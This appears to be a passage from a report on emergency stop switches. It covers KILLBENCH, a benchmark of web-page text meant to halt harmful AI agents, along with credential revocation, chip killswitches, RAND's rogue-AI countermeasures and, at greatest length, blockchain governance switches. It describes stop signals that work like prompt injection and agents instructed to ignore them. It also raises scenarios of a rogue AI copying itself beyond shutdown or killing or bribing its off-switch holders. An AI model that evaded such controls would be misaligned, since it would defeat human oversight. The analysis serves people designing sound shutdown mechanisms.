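Website owners have even less control over the agents that visit their sites. They usually cannot tell who runs an agent and have no access to its model or the computer it runs on, but they can change what the agent reads. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (Lee, Kim and Park, 2025) introduces KILLBENCH, a test of whether text on a web page can halt an agent that is doing something harmful.

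The test contains 550 harmful requests in eight categories, including collecting personal data, harassment and scanning websites for weaknesses. Each agent works on copies of websites in a closed environment and encounters the stop signal on the second page it visits. Lee and colleagues compared four kinds of stop signal.

- A direct command tells the agent to stop.
- A legal warning cites computer-crime laws and tells the agent that automated access is out of bounds.
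- An optimised string is a sequence of characters that a program has tuned to make a model refuse.
- AutoGuard is a text that another program selected through repeated trials, with the aim of leading the agent to conclude that its task is illegitimate.

Some models refuse a harmful request before they see any signal to halt. The main measure excludes these refusals because counting them as failures of the signal would be misleading. If an agent refuses 40 of 100 requests before seeing the signal and halts at the signal in 30 of the other 60, the signal's success rate is 50%.

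On this measure, AutoGuard stopped 47.1% of agents on average, the direct command 46.3%, the legal warning 22.6% and the optimised string 3.7%. Results varied widely between agents. AutoGuard stopped 98% of agents that used the model Grok-4.3 and could also see images of the pages, but the four signals averaged only 8.9% against Gemma4.

A person who runs a malicious agent can prepare it for such signals. When Lee and colleagues told agents in advance to ignore them, AutoGuard's average success rate fell to 16.4% and the direct command's to 7.7%. These are probably the most realistic results for a determined attacker. The signals may be more useful against agents whose operators have not thought about them, or a legitimate agent that has gone wrong.

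Even these rates are optimistic, because every agent that did not refuse at the start saw the signal. In practice, an agent might skip the page or drop the text while processing it. Lee and colleagues also ran each combination only once, and they measured whether agents stopped, not whether their actions would have caused real harm.

The signals also work in the same way as prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in a web page to take over a visiting agent. Developers are trying to make agents ignore such instructions. If they succeed without adding a way to recognise genuine stop signals, the protection against hijacking will also make it harder for others to halt an agent.

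### A signal that stops everybody

KILLBENCH also includes 250 legitimate tasks. The table compares the signals' effects on agents that used GPT-5.2, the only model on which Lee and colleagues ran these tasks. The table's middle column counts all harmful requests, including those the model refused on its own.

| Signal | Harmful requests halted at the signal | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---:|---:|
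| None | – | 78.7% |
| Direct command | 52.9% | 0.8% |
| AutoGuard | 50.0% | 22.0% |
| Legal warning | 31.9% | 1.6% |
| Optimised string | 6.1% | 48.4% |

The direct command halted about half of the harmful runs but prevented almost all legitimate work. AutoGuard did less damage but still eliminated nearly three-quarters of the legitimate successes. The optimised string seems less damaging only because it hardly stopped anything, and it still lowered the legitimate success rate by 30 percentage points.

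Anyone who can put text where an agent will read it can therefore stop the agent. A shop could post a stop signal in a customer review on a rival's site and turn away every shopper who uses an agent. In threshold terms, this is a 1-of-*n* switch, where *n* includes everyone who can write on the page. Anyone with $10 could also trigger WannaCry's killswitch, but that did no harm because no honest person needed the worm to keep running.

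Website owners can limit the damage by placing signals only where an agent could do something serious, such as on payment pages or tools for exporting data in bulk. Lee and colleagues see the signals as a stopgap until sites have an authenticated channel for telling agents what they may do. Signed messages would prevent a rival shop from forging a stop signal, but they would not make a malicious agent obey.

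### Revoking an agent's credentials

Credentials are the passwords, keys and digital tokens that let an agent use email, databases or payment services. Cancelling them blocks this access without the agent's cooperation, because the service rejects the agent's requests.

MuleSoft, part of the software company Salesforce, sells a product called Agent Kill Switch. Axios reports that an operator can use it to halt one request, one session, one agent or, in an emergency, a company's entire account. MuleSoft claims that the order holds even if an agent tries to evade it. An operator who suspects one agent can stop it and leave the others working. But an intruder who steals the operator's login gets the same options and would presumably halt the whole account.

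Services also have to find out when a credential is no longer valid. They can check with the issuer every time, but then a failure at the issuer stops every agent. Or credentials can expire quickly unless the issuer renews them. If they last an hour, a rogue agent may continue for up to an hour after the issuer decides to stop it, and an issuer outage of more than an hour stops all the honest agents too. A shorter lifetime stops rogue agents sooner but makes it more likely that an outage will stop the honest ones.

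Revocation is harder when agents work across several companies. An agent may hold credentials from ten issuers and may have passed some of its work to other agents with their own credentials. As with certificates for internet routes, revoking a credential near the top of the chain could also cut off legitimate work, while revoking only the one at the bottom might leave the rogue agent's helpers running. A common revocation standard would have to specify who may order all ten issuers to act, a rule that isn't needed for a product that one company uses for its own account.

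An agent without credentials loses access to other people's services, but a model on its operator's own computer can keep running. Stopping the model requires control of that computer.

### The argument over switches in chips

The most advanced AI models need large numbers of specialised chips, which few companies can make. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, proposed chips that would run only with a valid operating licence. Refusing to renew the licence would shut them down. As Axios notes, the think tank acknowledged that existing versions of the technology would need hardening against sophisticated attempts to bypass them, and that countries would have to coordinate to put it in all cutting-edge chips. Otherwise, an AI could move to chips without it.

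Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, rejected building kill switches into chips in August 2025. Its *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* calls such controls "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". Nvidia's chips are in medical scanners, air-traffic radar systems and self-driving cars as well as AI data centres, so one flaw in a universal switch could affect all of them. The company compares building in a kill switch to letting a car dealer keep a remote control for the parking brake. It also cites the Clipper Chip, a 1993 American encryption device that gave the government a way to read protected messages. Security researchers found serious flaws in it.

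The security argument is sound, though limited. A switch in every chip is a shared component, like those that failed at Bybit and Binance. Nvidia has a commercial interest in selling chips that nobody else can turn off, but the risk exists regardless.

Nvidia accepts a weaker alternative, which is optional software that the customer controls, such as the feature that lets people erase a lost phone remotely. This helps an owner whose chips have been stolen, but it offers no protection when the owner is using them for an attack, which is the case that supporters of a licence have in mind.

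*The Chip Security Act*, a reply to Nvidia from the advocacy group Center for AI Safety Action Fund, agrees that chips should have no killswitches. It argues that Nvidia has misunderstood the bill, whose purpose is to locate smuggled chips. The bill's supporters want exporters to be able to check that a chip sold to Malaysia, for example, has not ended up in China.

Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes one way to check where a chip is. A server at a known place sends a signal to the chip, and the chip replies with proof of its identity. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds must be less than about 300 km away. According to the Action Fund, a software update could add this check to existing chips, and the check would locate them to within about 50 miles without affecting their work.

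Location checks and killswitches are separate unless someone connects them. If chips had to prove their location to renew their licences, an attacker could shut down an honest data centre by delaying its chips' replies, because the delay makes a chip look farther away than it is. The Action Fund's assurance applies to a check that only reports a location.

### What the Chip Security Act requires

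Nvidia had some reason for concern in 2025. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* notes that the original bill would have required officials to assess whether chips needed further mechanisms, including a killswitch. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a softer version by 42 votes to none in March 2026. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reports that this version did not require companies to include location tracking or remote shutdown.

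Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which the bill's House sponsor offered for the annual defence bill in June, gives the Commerce Department a year to require a security mechanism on exported AI chips. The mechanism must allow reliable checks on whether someone has illegally diverted the chip. Regular inspections of the data centre can qualify, so the mechanism need not be electronic. The rules do not cover chips inside the United States.

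This text does not require a killswitch, and its rules of construction bar anyone from reading the section as directing the Commerce Secretary to require one. The Action Fund overstates the effect of similar wording by describing it as an explicit ban. The wording does not stop a manufacturer from building a killswitch, and another clause preserves the Secretary's existing enforcement powers under export-control law. The Secretary may also require stronger mechanisms after later reviews, though the same rules of construction would apply.

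The Act was not yet law in early December 2026. The Senate had put it in its version of the defence bill, but the Trump administration had not endorsed it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* then reported that the last lawmaker whose consent was needed had agreed to include it in the final package with few changes. Congress still had to pass the package, as it has done every year for half a century. Nvidia announced that it would require some overseas companies that rent out AI computing to use its chip-tracking software. An industry group that includes Nvidia had earlier called such tracking untested and possibly infeasible.

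### Weekly permission for every chip

Vitalik Buterin proposed a killswitch for AI chips in January 2025. The chips would keep running only if several international bodies renewed their approval every week. Each approval would be valid for all the chips or none, so nobody could use the killswitch to shut down one country's data centres and leave another's running.

Buterin's proposal requires signatures to keep the system running, whereas the ferry council uses them to stop it, so withholding a signature can cause a shutdown. Suppose three bodies must all sign. By the threshold arithmetic set out earlier, the number of bodies needed to prevent approval is *n* − *t* + 1 = 3 − 3 + 1 = 1. An adversary therefore needs to control only one body to shut down the world's AI chips, but all three to force them to keep running.

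If an adversary has an independent 10% chance of controlling each body, the chance of a hostile shutdown is 27% and the chance of blocking a necessary one is 0.1%. Requiring two approvals out of three would make both chances 2.8%. Requiring all three is better only if failing to stop a dangerous AI would be far worse than stopping all AI by mistake. Many supporters of such a switch believe that it would be, but they should expect more false stops under this rule.

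Some of those stops would be accidents. If each body had a one-in-a-thousand chance of missing its deadline each week, the chance of at least one worldwide shutdown in a year would be about 14%. A body might also refuse to sign until the others met its demands, and it could make new demands before every restart.

The all-or-nothing rule gives some protection against this, because a government that captured one of the bodies would switch off its own chips too. This reasoning resembles the argument that large token holders will not damage their own network, and has the same weakness. A government with few AI chips would lose little, and one that wanted to hold back a rival's AI industry might accept the loss of its own. Under the rule, the bodies also could not stop one data centre running a dangerous model without stopping every other data centre.

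The switch would also be slow, because chips that had just received approval could run for another seven days. That delay might be acceptable if the danger developed over months, but such a slow switch would not have helped in any of the blockchain thefts described earlier.

Weekly approval does have an advantage over a switch that someone must press, because killing or silencing the holders stops the chips. Wittkotter and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Principles for new ASI Safety Paradigms*, discuss the fear that a superintelligent AI might kill the people who could switch it off or bribe them to sabotage the switch. They propose off-switches on all devices, with dead man's switches that would trigger if no humans were left or if anyone tampered with the mechanism. Triggering on tampering makes blocking harder but capture much easier, since an attacker who wants a shutdown could cause one by tampering.

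### Shutting down the internet

If a rogue AI had already spread and the chips had no killswitch, governments might consider cutting the connections between the chips. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2025) examines this as one of three last resorts against an AI that threatens catastrophe. The others are high-altitude electromagnetic pulses, which would damage electronics, and AI tools built to fight the rogue system. Vermeer chose measures that a single actor could in principle take on short notice, and he calls the analysis preliminary.

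Such drastic measures are discussed because an AI might be running in several places at once. Vox, reporting on the study, notes that models such as Claude and ChatGPT already run across multiple data centres, and that a rogue AI could copy itself to other servers faster than people could turn them off. 112.ua's *How to Stop a Rampant AI*, a summary of the same report, adds that the internet's redundancy could make a complete global shutdown practically impossible.

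A government can order its own country's internet providers to disconnect, but no one can order every network in the world to do so, and a few that stayed connected could be enough for an AI to keep moving. Disabling the root key of the domain name system would not stop the AI either, because copies of it that already had one another's numerical addresses would not need to look up names.

Shutting down the internet would also leave the computers running. A copy of the AI in a single data centre could keep working, cut off from the others, until somebody turned off the power. The people trying to find the data centres running the AI would also have lost internet access.

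## Design responses that change who can pull the switch

Governments would have to consider cutting off the internet only if they had no working switch for the AI itself. The designers of a blockchain protocol can build a switch in advance, but it has to stop the thief without being available to people like the bridge owner. Many of their designs change who can trigger the switch, how many people have to agree, or what triggering it costs them.

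### MakerDAO's Emergency Shutdown Module

MakerDAO, now called Sky, is a lending protocol whose users lock up collateral and borrow DAI, a token meant to be worth a dollar. Holders of its governance token, MKR, vote on its rules, so a hostile majority could change them to take the collateral. The Emergency Shutdown Module (ESM) let a minority of holders shut down the system before that happened.

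According to Sky's *Emergency Shutdown*, the module's documentation, holders who wanted a shutdown deposited MKR and lost it permanently, whether or not the shutdown went ahead. Once the deposits reached a threshold, anyone could start the shutdown, which would unwind the loans and return the collateral. Anyone could also use the module to strip the voters of their authority over MakerDAO's contracts.

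The module was meant to protect against a hostile majority or a critical bug, such as one that let a thief take collateral. After a bug, the remaining holders could vote to compensate the depositors with new MKR, though nothing obliged them to. A hostile majority would refuse, so the depositors would have to launch a copy of the protocol that restored their tokens and destroyed the majority's.

#### What an attack would have cost in June 2022

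The ESM also gave anyone with enough money a way to shut down MakerDAO. *Setting the Emergency Shutdown Module (ESM) Threshold*, a study from about June 2022, estimates whether a short seller could profit from a shutdown. The attacker would borrow MKR and sell it, burn other MKR to trigger the shutdown, and buy back the borrowed amount after the price fell.

At the time, MKR cost about $1,500 and the threshold was 150,000 tokens. The study assumes that the attacker could borrow at most 110,000 MKR and that the price would fall by 95%, to $75.

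- Burned tokens: 150,000 × $1,500 = $225 million
- Profit on the short: 110,000 × ($1,500 − $75) = $156.75 million
- Net loss: $68.25 million

The attacker would also have needed $165 million in collateral for the borrowed tokens, so the attack required $390 million up front. Burning sets the resale price *R* to zero in the earlier formula for bought votes, so the attacker loses the whole purchase price.

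On these figures, an attack would have broken even at a threshold of 104,500 MKR. The threshold was 100,000 MKR until a proposal of 25 May, MakerDAO's *Raise the ESM Minimum Threshold, MKR Vesting* (2022), raised it. At 100,000 MKR, the attack would have made $6.75 million. Such a small profit would probably have disappeared in practice, because in the study the attacker can buy 150,000 tokens without pushing up the price. The market was so thin that selling 10,000 tokens could have halved the price.

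An attacker could also have bet against DAI or ether, which the calculation leaves out. A government might not care about the loss. North Korea took more than six times $225 million from Bybit. The study concludes that disabling the module might be prudent if such attackers were a concern.

#### Why honest holders might not have used it

The cost discouraged honest holders too. Someone with 1,500 MKR, 1% of the threshold, would have burned $2.25 million to help save the protocol. Selling the tokens before others heard about the problem would have been much more profitable, and every other holder could reason the same way. The study identified no situation in which holders would clearly want to trigger the module.

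Depositors also had to gather the tokens without alerting the majority, because a partial deposit would have warned voters, who could then disarm the module. According to Sky's documentation, even honest voters might have disarmed it to stop trolls. Delegates could not deposit the MKR they voted with, so owners had to deposit their own tokens.

MakerDAO's contributors considered gentler versions of emergency shutdown. *A new defence against governance attacks* proposed changing how MKR holders triggered the Emergency Shutdown Module (ESM). Speakers on a governance call described a separate contract, DSS Defender, that would have locked the protocol in its current state once holders had deposited enough MKR. Depositors could then have moved their tokens only to the ESM.

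#### How the threshold outgrew the module's purpose

*Emergency Shutdown*, an undated copy of MakerDAO's manual, gives a threshold of 50,000 MKR for triggering a shutdown. A vote in February 2022 raised it to 100,000, and the May proposal raised it to 150,000. By November 2024 it was 300,000.

The increases made a hostile shutdown more expensive, but MakerDAO's contributors knew the increases would also make a legitimate one harder. *G&R #163 Snippet* summarises an October 2021 call about a threshold of 15% of all MKR. Speakers worried that people could profit from a shutdown by shorting MKR or buying DAI cheaply. Others replied that 150,000 tokens was a lot compared with the number used in votes, and that holders might not gather them quickly enough. Nobody knew how much MKR was in wallets whose owners had lost their keys.

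In late November, Sky's *Aave Lido Market USDS DDM Parameters Adjustments, ALLOCATOR-SPARK-A DC-IAM Changes* (2024) proposed a further increase to 500,000. The increase was one of 13 items that voters had to accept or reject together. Another item lengthened the delay before decisions took effect from 16 to 30 hours. A decision passed on 7 December took effect exactly 30 hours later, so the package evidently passed.

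The study had put 150,000 MKR at more than 15% of the supply, so the threshold of 500,000 MKR was more than half of the 2022 supply. A minority could hardly reach it, and holders who could would usually do better to win a vote and keep their tokens. MakerDAO's *Voting Portal* recorded only 75,191 MKR behind the winning proposal in December, so closing the protocol took more than six times as many tokens as winning that vote.

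The module's authority also no longer covered every contract, because each new one had to be set up to recognise it. MakerDAO's *Emergency Spell for Emergency Shutdown Governance Vulnerability* (2023) was an urgent proposal to fix three contracts that did not recognise it. In September 2024, Sky's *Out-of-schedule Executive Vote* (2024) deliberately did not give the module authority over the contracts behind Sky's new tokens.

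Sky (2025) disabled the module through a proposal of 15 May that set the threshold to infinity, much as the study had suggested three years earlier. The proposal presents this as one of eleven steps in moving from MKR to a new governance token, SKY, and gives no other reason. The risk of a malicious shutdown, which Elem and Talmon emphasise, may well have mattered, but the proposal does not mention it. ChainSecurity's *Sky ChiefMigration Audit*, which reviewed the code for the move, excluded the economic effects of disabling the module from its scope.

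According to Elem and Talmon, no major protocol has carried out a full shutdown by governance during a crisis. The ESM may have deterred a hostile majority without being triggered, but neither a successful deterrent nor an untested one leaves a record.

### Security councils

Protocols have increasingly given emergency powers to a security council, a small group of named people who can act without burning tokens. An attacker can no longer trigger the switch just by buying tokens and has to corrupt or replace council members. But the members are few and easy to identify, which makes them easier to bribe, threaten or deceive.

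Aave's guardians can pause one of its lending markets or the whole protocol. They act through a multisig and hold this power for a limited time, while token holders make other decisions. An informal vote in August 2022 supported renewing the guardians' role, according to Consensys, an Ethereum software company. Because the role must be renewed, voters can regularly replace guardians who have performed badly, but an attacker also knows the date by which to buy votes.

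Curve, an exchange mainly for stablecoins, has given its council, the Emergency DAO, much less power. The council can stop the issue of new CRV, Curve's token, or pause a reserve that supports the price of Curve's stablecoin. It cannot freeze deposits or withdrawals, so someone who captured it could not trap users' money. Elem and Talmon credit it with managing the response to a $62 million exploit in July 2023 and cite this as evidence that a council can act quickly. But a council that cannot stop withdrawals has few ways to keep a thief from taking money out.

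The theft from Radiant Capital shows why a council also needs a way to remove its own members. The thief had compromised hardware wallets that held signing keys, and removing those signers from the multisig took up to four and a half hours after the council's pause. If the thief had controlled enough keys to block decisions, they could have blocked the removal of those signers. A separate vote of token holders could remove them instead, though it would take longer.

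Staggering a council's elections makes it harder to take over. Suppose the ferry council fills no more than two of its five seats at any election. The bridge owner needs four members to trigger the switch, so he must win two elections, which gives the honest voters time to respond. But the thief needs only two members to block it and could get them in one election.

#### Outsiders who can block the company

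Networks built on top of Ethereum, such as Arbitrum, often have a security council that can replace their software in an emergency. If the council's members all work for one company, that company controls the switch, however many people have to sign. L2BEAT, a website that assesses these networks, therefore requires a council to include enough outsiders to block a decision.

The council needs enough outsiders to block a decision, which takes *n* − *t* + 1 members when *t* of *n* must sign. If nine of twelve members must sign, it needs 12 − 9 + 1 = 4 outsiders. The other eight seats can go to insiders, who are then one signature short of the threshold. If only seven members must sign, the council needs six outsiders.

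Requiring outsiders' signatures prevents a company, or someone who has taken it over, from using the switch alone. But if a council requires nine signatures and the company holds eight seats, the company has to persuade only one outsider. An attacker who has deceived all the company's signers with a compromised signing tool also needs only one outsider's signature. The outsiders must also be independent in practice, unlike the Uniswap delegates who had ties to a16z.

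The rule makes a legitimate stop easier to block if the outsiders are slow or hard to reach. On the nine-signature council, four sleeping outsiders can prevent an emergency repair even if all the insiders agree. The company's employees are usually the first to know that something is wrong, so designers have good reason to let them pause the network, but not change its software, without outsiders' approval.

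### Few to pause, many to restart

A protocol can set a low threshold for pausing and a higher one for restarting or changing the rules. Suppose any two members of a seven-member council can pause the contract, but five must agree to restart it. The table compares this with a council that needs four signatures for everything. As in the earlier example, the adversary has an independent 10% chance of controlling each member.

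| What the adversary wants | Four signatures for everything | Two to pause, five to restart |
|---|---:|---:|
| To prevent a necessary pause | 4 members (0.27%) | 6 members (0.0006%) |
| To start a false pause | 4 members (0.27%) | 2 members (15%) |
| To start a false pause and prevent a restart | 4 members (0.27%) | 3 members (2.6%) |
| To force a restart before the repair | 4 members (0.27%) | 5 members (0.018%) |

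The unequal thresholds protect much better against the thief, who can hardly prevent a pause or force an early restart. They also work better when members are absent. If each honest member fails to respond one time in five, the chance that a necessary pause fails drops from about 10% to 0.26%.

The bridge owner benefits from the same change. False pauses become far easier, and a lasting one takes three corrupt members instead of four. If the council needed only four signatures to restart, a lasting pause would again take four corrupt members, but the thief would also need only four to restart too early.

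If exactly two members are corrupt, the other five can restart the contract if all of them are available, but the two can pause it again repeatedly. The protocol could suspend the pausing rights of members whose pauses the others overturn. But an honest member who sees something suspicious might then hesitate for fear of being wrong, which the low threshold was meant to prevent.

The trade-off suits the ferry passengers, who can tolerate many short delays more easily than losing their fares. It is harder to justify for a network that runs payments for hospitals.

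Liqwid's core team can pause the protocol with one signature, and a Pause Guardian multisig can pause it with four. The team can act faster, while the Guardian adds oversight and a backup if the team does not act. But either one alone can trigger a false pause, so the Guardian gives no protection if someone steals the core team's key.

Elem and Talmon argue more generally that protocols get into trouble when they use votes to contain thefts, since votes are better suited to recovery. Sui and Gnosis Chain roughly followed this division, but each had to work out part of the procedure during its own crisis.

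### Rules against bought votes

Token holders elect councils and can usually change the councils' powers, so a council remains exposed to anyone who can buy an election. Designers have tried to make purchased and borrowed votes less useful.

#### Counting votes from an earlier date

A snapshot counts the tokens that each person held at an earlier block, which defeats flash loans like the one used at Beanstalk.

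Many protocols take the snapshot when voting opens, shortly after somebody submits a proposal. This favours an attacker, who knows when the proposal is coming and can have tokens ready, while opponents may learn of it too late to get votes. A proposal in the ENS documentation warned that the one-block delay before voting left the organisation open to attack, and reported that its governance working group had agreed on 24 hours. Consensys described a similar Aave proposal in 2022 to add a day between a proposal and the start of voting.

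With that extra day, opponents can buy tokens or recall ones they have lent out. An attacker who knows the date can still take an ordinary loan that covers the snapshot. Borrowing $2 million worth of ferry tokens at 10% a year costs about $550 for one day.

Attackers can also sell or return their tokens after the snapshot and keep their votes. They then no longer lose money if the decision harms the protocol, so a rule against flash loans weakens the usual argument that large holders will protect the value of what they own.

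#### Locking tokens up

Liu and colleagues describe the token locker, which holds tokens for a set period to influence how their owners behave. If voters have to lock their tokens until well after a decision takes effect, they bear any fall in the price. Borrowing also becomes much more expensive. The $2 million loan that costs $550 for a day costs $200,000 for a year, and few lenders would agree to have their tokens locked.

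A speaker on MakerDAO's October 2021 call suggested counting only MKR that had been in a wallet for a certain time. A protocol could combine this holding period before the vote with a lock-up after it. Neither would have excluded the attackers at Compound, who had spent four months buying tokens, and a lock-up would have hurt them only if the price fell.

Voters can still offset losses on locked tokens by shorting the token. Exchanges that vote with their customers' deposits, as happened on Steem, pass the risk to those customers.

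Lock-ups also discourage ordinary holders from voting, because they may want to sell quickly. If fewer of them vote, the attacker needs fewer tokens to win. A long lock-up could therefore make a takeover cheaper for an attacker who intends to keep the tokens.

#### Delays before a decision takes effect

A timelock makes everyone wait between a decision and its execution. MakerDAO proposed its first timelock, a 24-hour delay, in December 2019. According to MakerDAO's *Governance Polls*, it was meant to let token holders review changes before they took effect.

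A delay suits a rule change because a harmful rule does nothing until it takes effect. In the meantime, users can read the code, object or withdraw their money, and most good changes lose little by waiting 48 hours. The same delay would make an emergency pause useless, because the harm is already happening and a thief may be able to empty the contract in 20 minutes.

MakerDAO faced this problem when it lengthened its delay from 12 to 72 hours and withdrew a special permission to freeze the price feeds that value borrowers' collateral. These changes made the freeze harder to abuse, but also nearly impossible to use in time. A contributor explained on a call that nobody could now stop a faulty feed without waiting three days.

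On the call in 2021, MakerDAO's contributors disagreed about a proposed four-day delay. It would have given them more time to find another solution before resorting to the ESM. However, they usually dealt with critical problems within 24 hours, and some thought the existing two-day delay was already too long. Four days would have been far too slow in a market crash.

Sky later tried to avoid the choice with "standby spells", prepared emergency actions that skip the delay. Each does one thing, such as stopping a price feed or reducing a lending limit to zero. Other changes still have to wait. An attacker who gained control of the standby spells could disrupt lending immediately, but could not use them to rewrite the protocol.

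A delay can also slow defenders. In February 2025, Sky's *Out-of-Schedule Executive Vote* (2025) proposed urgent changes to protect the protocol from possible governance attacks, including a shorter timelock. Chainflow's *The MakerDAO Governance Attack and the Debate Around Governance Transparency* describes the reduction as from 30 hours to 18. Countermeasures could take effect 12 hours sooner, but so could an attacker's proposal.

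The same package let holders borrow more against their MKR and post less collateral for each loan. Blockworks' *Emergency Sky proposal sparks governance debate* reports that critics objected to the added financial risk and to how quickly the changes passed. An emergency procedure can therefore let insiders make controversial changes before opponents organise, even if the emergency is real. By May, the timelock was 48 hours.

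A council can also be allowed to pause immediately, while changes to its membership or powers are delayed long enough for users to leave. The ferry passengers could then withdraw their fares before a council elected with the bridge owner's tokens took office.

#### Cancelling a pending decision

A timelock is more useful if someone can cancel a bad decision before the delay ends. Compound gave a vetoer this power after the 2024 attack. A vetoer can respond quickly and does not need to outvote the attacker, but anyone who corrupts the vetoer can stop every proposal, including repairs and any attempt to remove the vetoer.

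The Sky vote that disabled the ESM also registered Protego, a contract that lets voters cancel a decision during its timelock. Protego helps if an attacker wins a vote because most holders were not paying attention, as happened at Compound. The defenders then have until the end of the delay to assemble more votes than the attacker.

Protego is a poor substitute for the ESM against an attacker who has a lasting majority. The ESM let a minority defeat such an attacker, at a high price, whereas Protego requires the defenders to win a vote. An attacker who controls the voting can also use Protego to cancel the defenders' proposals, including one that would fix a flaw the attacker is exploiting. Sky removed the ESM, which a rich outsider could have used to shut it down, but this also took away minority holders' means of defeating a hostile majority.

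### Courts, governments and coercion

The main objection to councils is that they restore the central authority that a blockchain was supposed to avoid. A court cannot easily give orders to thousands of anonymous token holders, but it can order named council members to freeze an account. A government can threaten them with prison, and a criminal can threaten their families. None of this requires stealing a key, because the members sign with their own keys.

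The threshold arithmetic applies to countries as well as individuals. If *t* members live in one country, its courts can order them to use the switch. If *n* − *t* + 1 live there, the courts can forbid them from taking part, which leaves too few members elsewhere to use it. Spreading the members across countries helps, unless their governments cooperate or the members all work for the same company.

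Supporters reply that voters can limit a council's powers and take them back. If a court ordered Curve's Emergency DAO to freeze a customer's deposit, the members could not comply. Aave's guardians lose their authority if nobody renews it. Elem and Talmon compare these limits with constitutional rules on emergencies, under which a government may use only the powers the law gives it, in proportion to the danger and to restore normal order.

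The comparison also shows that such limits can fail through repeated renewal. Israel has repeatedly renewed its state of emergency since 1948, and some of its laws depend on the declaration remaining in force. Token holders could also renew a council's powers out of habit, because that is easier than working out how to manage without them.

Revocation also takes time. A court order or a threat can produce a freeze within hours, while voters may need days to dismiss council members and must then wait for the timelock. Voters can therefore prevent the next abuse more easily than they can stop one in progress. An attacker who has bought a majority of the votes can also use the power to dismiss council members to capture the switch.

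Limits on what the council can do are therefore more reliable than the right to dismiss it. They work even if all the members are under pressure, as long as the members can't remove them. The limits make the council less useful to a government or a kidnapper, but they also restrict an honest council facing a theft that nobody foresaw.

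## Design responses that limit what the switch can do

Designers can also assume that an attacker will one day capture the switch, and limit what the attacker could do with it. Lido, a staking service on Ethereum, has such a switch. According to Lido's *Emergency Brakes*, any three members of a group of five can stop people from moving wstETH, a token that represents staked ether, between Ethereum and other chains. They can also pause Easy Track, a quick procedure for routine decisions. An attacker who corrupted three members could strand tokens on one chain but could not take them with this power alone. Lido's *stETH superuser functions* lists the roles that can create, destroy or pause its main token, and who holds them, so outsiders can check what an attacker would gain by capturing each role.

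### Narrow switches

In the 52 interventions that Elem and Talmon examined, narrow switches did no worse than broad ones at saving money, even though a thief can go around a narrow switch, as the thief at Sonic did. Interventions that stopped one function or particular accounts had an average success score of 43.5% and a median of 25.8%, compared with 40.4% and 10.0% for those that stopped a whole protocol or chain. The narrow interventions were also slightly faster, with a median of 90 minutes instead of 114. However, holders may have used narrow switches mainly when they already knew what to stop, which would make these switches look more effective than they are. The scores also leave out harm to bystanders, which Elem and Talmon infer from the scope of the intervention.

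Knowing what to stop is often the hard part. If a thief spreads $10 million over 1,000 new accounts, the switch holder has to freeze all 1,000, and some of the money may already have reached people who sold the thief something in good faith.

A power to freeze accounts also lets whoever captures it choose the victims. Halting a chain gives all its users reason to protest, but freezing one account harms only its owner. If the bridge owner captured this power over ferry accounts, he could freeze his largest opponents' accounts the day before a vote, or make a rival pay to get its money back. Steem's validators used a freeze in 2020 to keep five accounts from voting.

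The power can be broad even if each use is narrow. After a theft from Yearn, an investment protocol, in November 2025, the issuer of the token pxETH destroyed 857.49 pxETH in the thief's wallet, worth about $2.4 million, and issued replacements to Yearn. Elem and Talmon rightly present this as a surgical remedy, but the issuer can destroy any other holder's tokens in the same way.

Stopping a function avoids much of this danger, because all its users lose it at once. Aave's emergency administrators, for example, can pause the reserve of a single asset. The designer still has to consider which functions depend on each other. On a lending protocol, borrowers whose collateral falls in value must repay part of the loan or lose the collateral in a forced sale, called a liquidation. A captor who stopped repayments but left liquidations running could buy the collateral cheaply while its owners could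 not save it. Pausing both protects the borrowers, but lenders bear the loss if prices keep falling.

Holders can also publish their criteria in advance. Elem and Talmon advised GnosisDAO, which governs Gnosis Chain, to set thresholds for intervening, such as the share of the chain's money affected, and to publish them before the next incident. Someone who captured the switch could ignore the criteria, but everyone would see that the freeze did not meet them.

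### Pauses and powers that expire

An automatic expiry limits the damage from a captured pause switch only if the attacker can't keep renewing the pause. Suppose the ferry council can pause the fare contract for three days, after which payments resume unless the council renews the pause. Someone who has captured four members will keep renewing it unless renewal requires someone else's consent or the contract refuses another pause for a while. With a 27-day wait after each three-day pause, the attacker could stop the contract for at most a tenth of the time.

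The thief could exploit that wait by provoking a pause with some suspicious withdrawals, letting it run out, and robbing the contract while nobody can pause it. A three-day pause may also be too short for a repair. If changing the contract takes a five-day vote and a two-day timelock, the flaw is open again for four days before the repair takes effect.

The power to pause can also expire, as it had for Balancer's older pools. Elem and Talmon recommend that it expire only after the code has passed explicit security milestones, such as formal verification (a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification) and a long period in which the protocol offers rewards for finding flaws and nobody finds a critical one.

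This is better than a fixed date, because the power stays in place if the checks take longer than planned. But it might not have saved Balancer. DL News' *Balancer hacker loses $20m after StakeWise uses loophole to take back funds* notes that some of the industry's best-known security firms had audited the protocol. The flaw still went undiscovered for years, so the pools might well have passed a test that only required a set period without anyone finding a flaw. Formal verification would have caught the error only if somebody had specified the arithmetic precisely enough. Someone also has to certify that the code has passed, and a thief who knew of a flaw would gain from an early certificate.

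Elem and Talmon also want councils to need periodic reauthorisation. This limits how long a captured council can last, but the thief could also block a stop by making the renewal fail. Low turnout may make it fail even if the thief does nothing. A protocol could extend the council's powers whenever too few people vote, but an unpopular council might then stay in power because voters are apathetic.

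### Letting users leave during a pause

Much of the harm from a captured pause comes from trapping people's money. If a bridge lets users withdraw their funds while deposits are paused, its owner cannot hold the money to ransom. Alston and colleagues argue that oppressive governance cannot survive in private systems where members can easily leave and competitors offer them a better say.

They also point out that attackers can exploit the exit mechanism itself. The flaw in The DAO was in its withdrawal procedure, so a pause that left withdrawals open would have let the theft continue.

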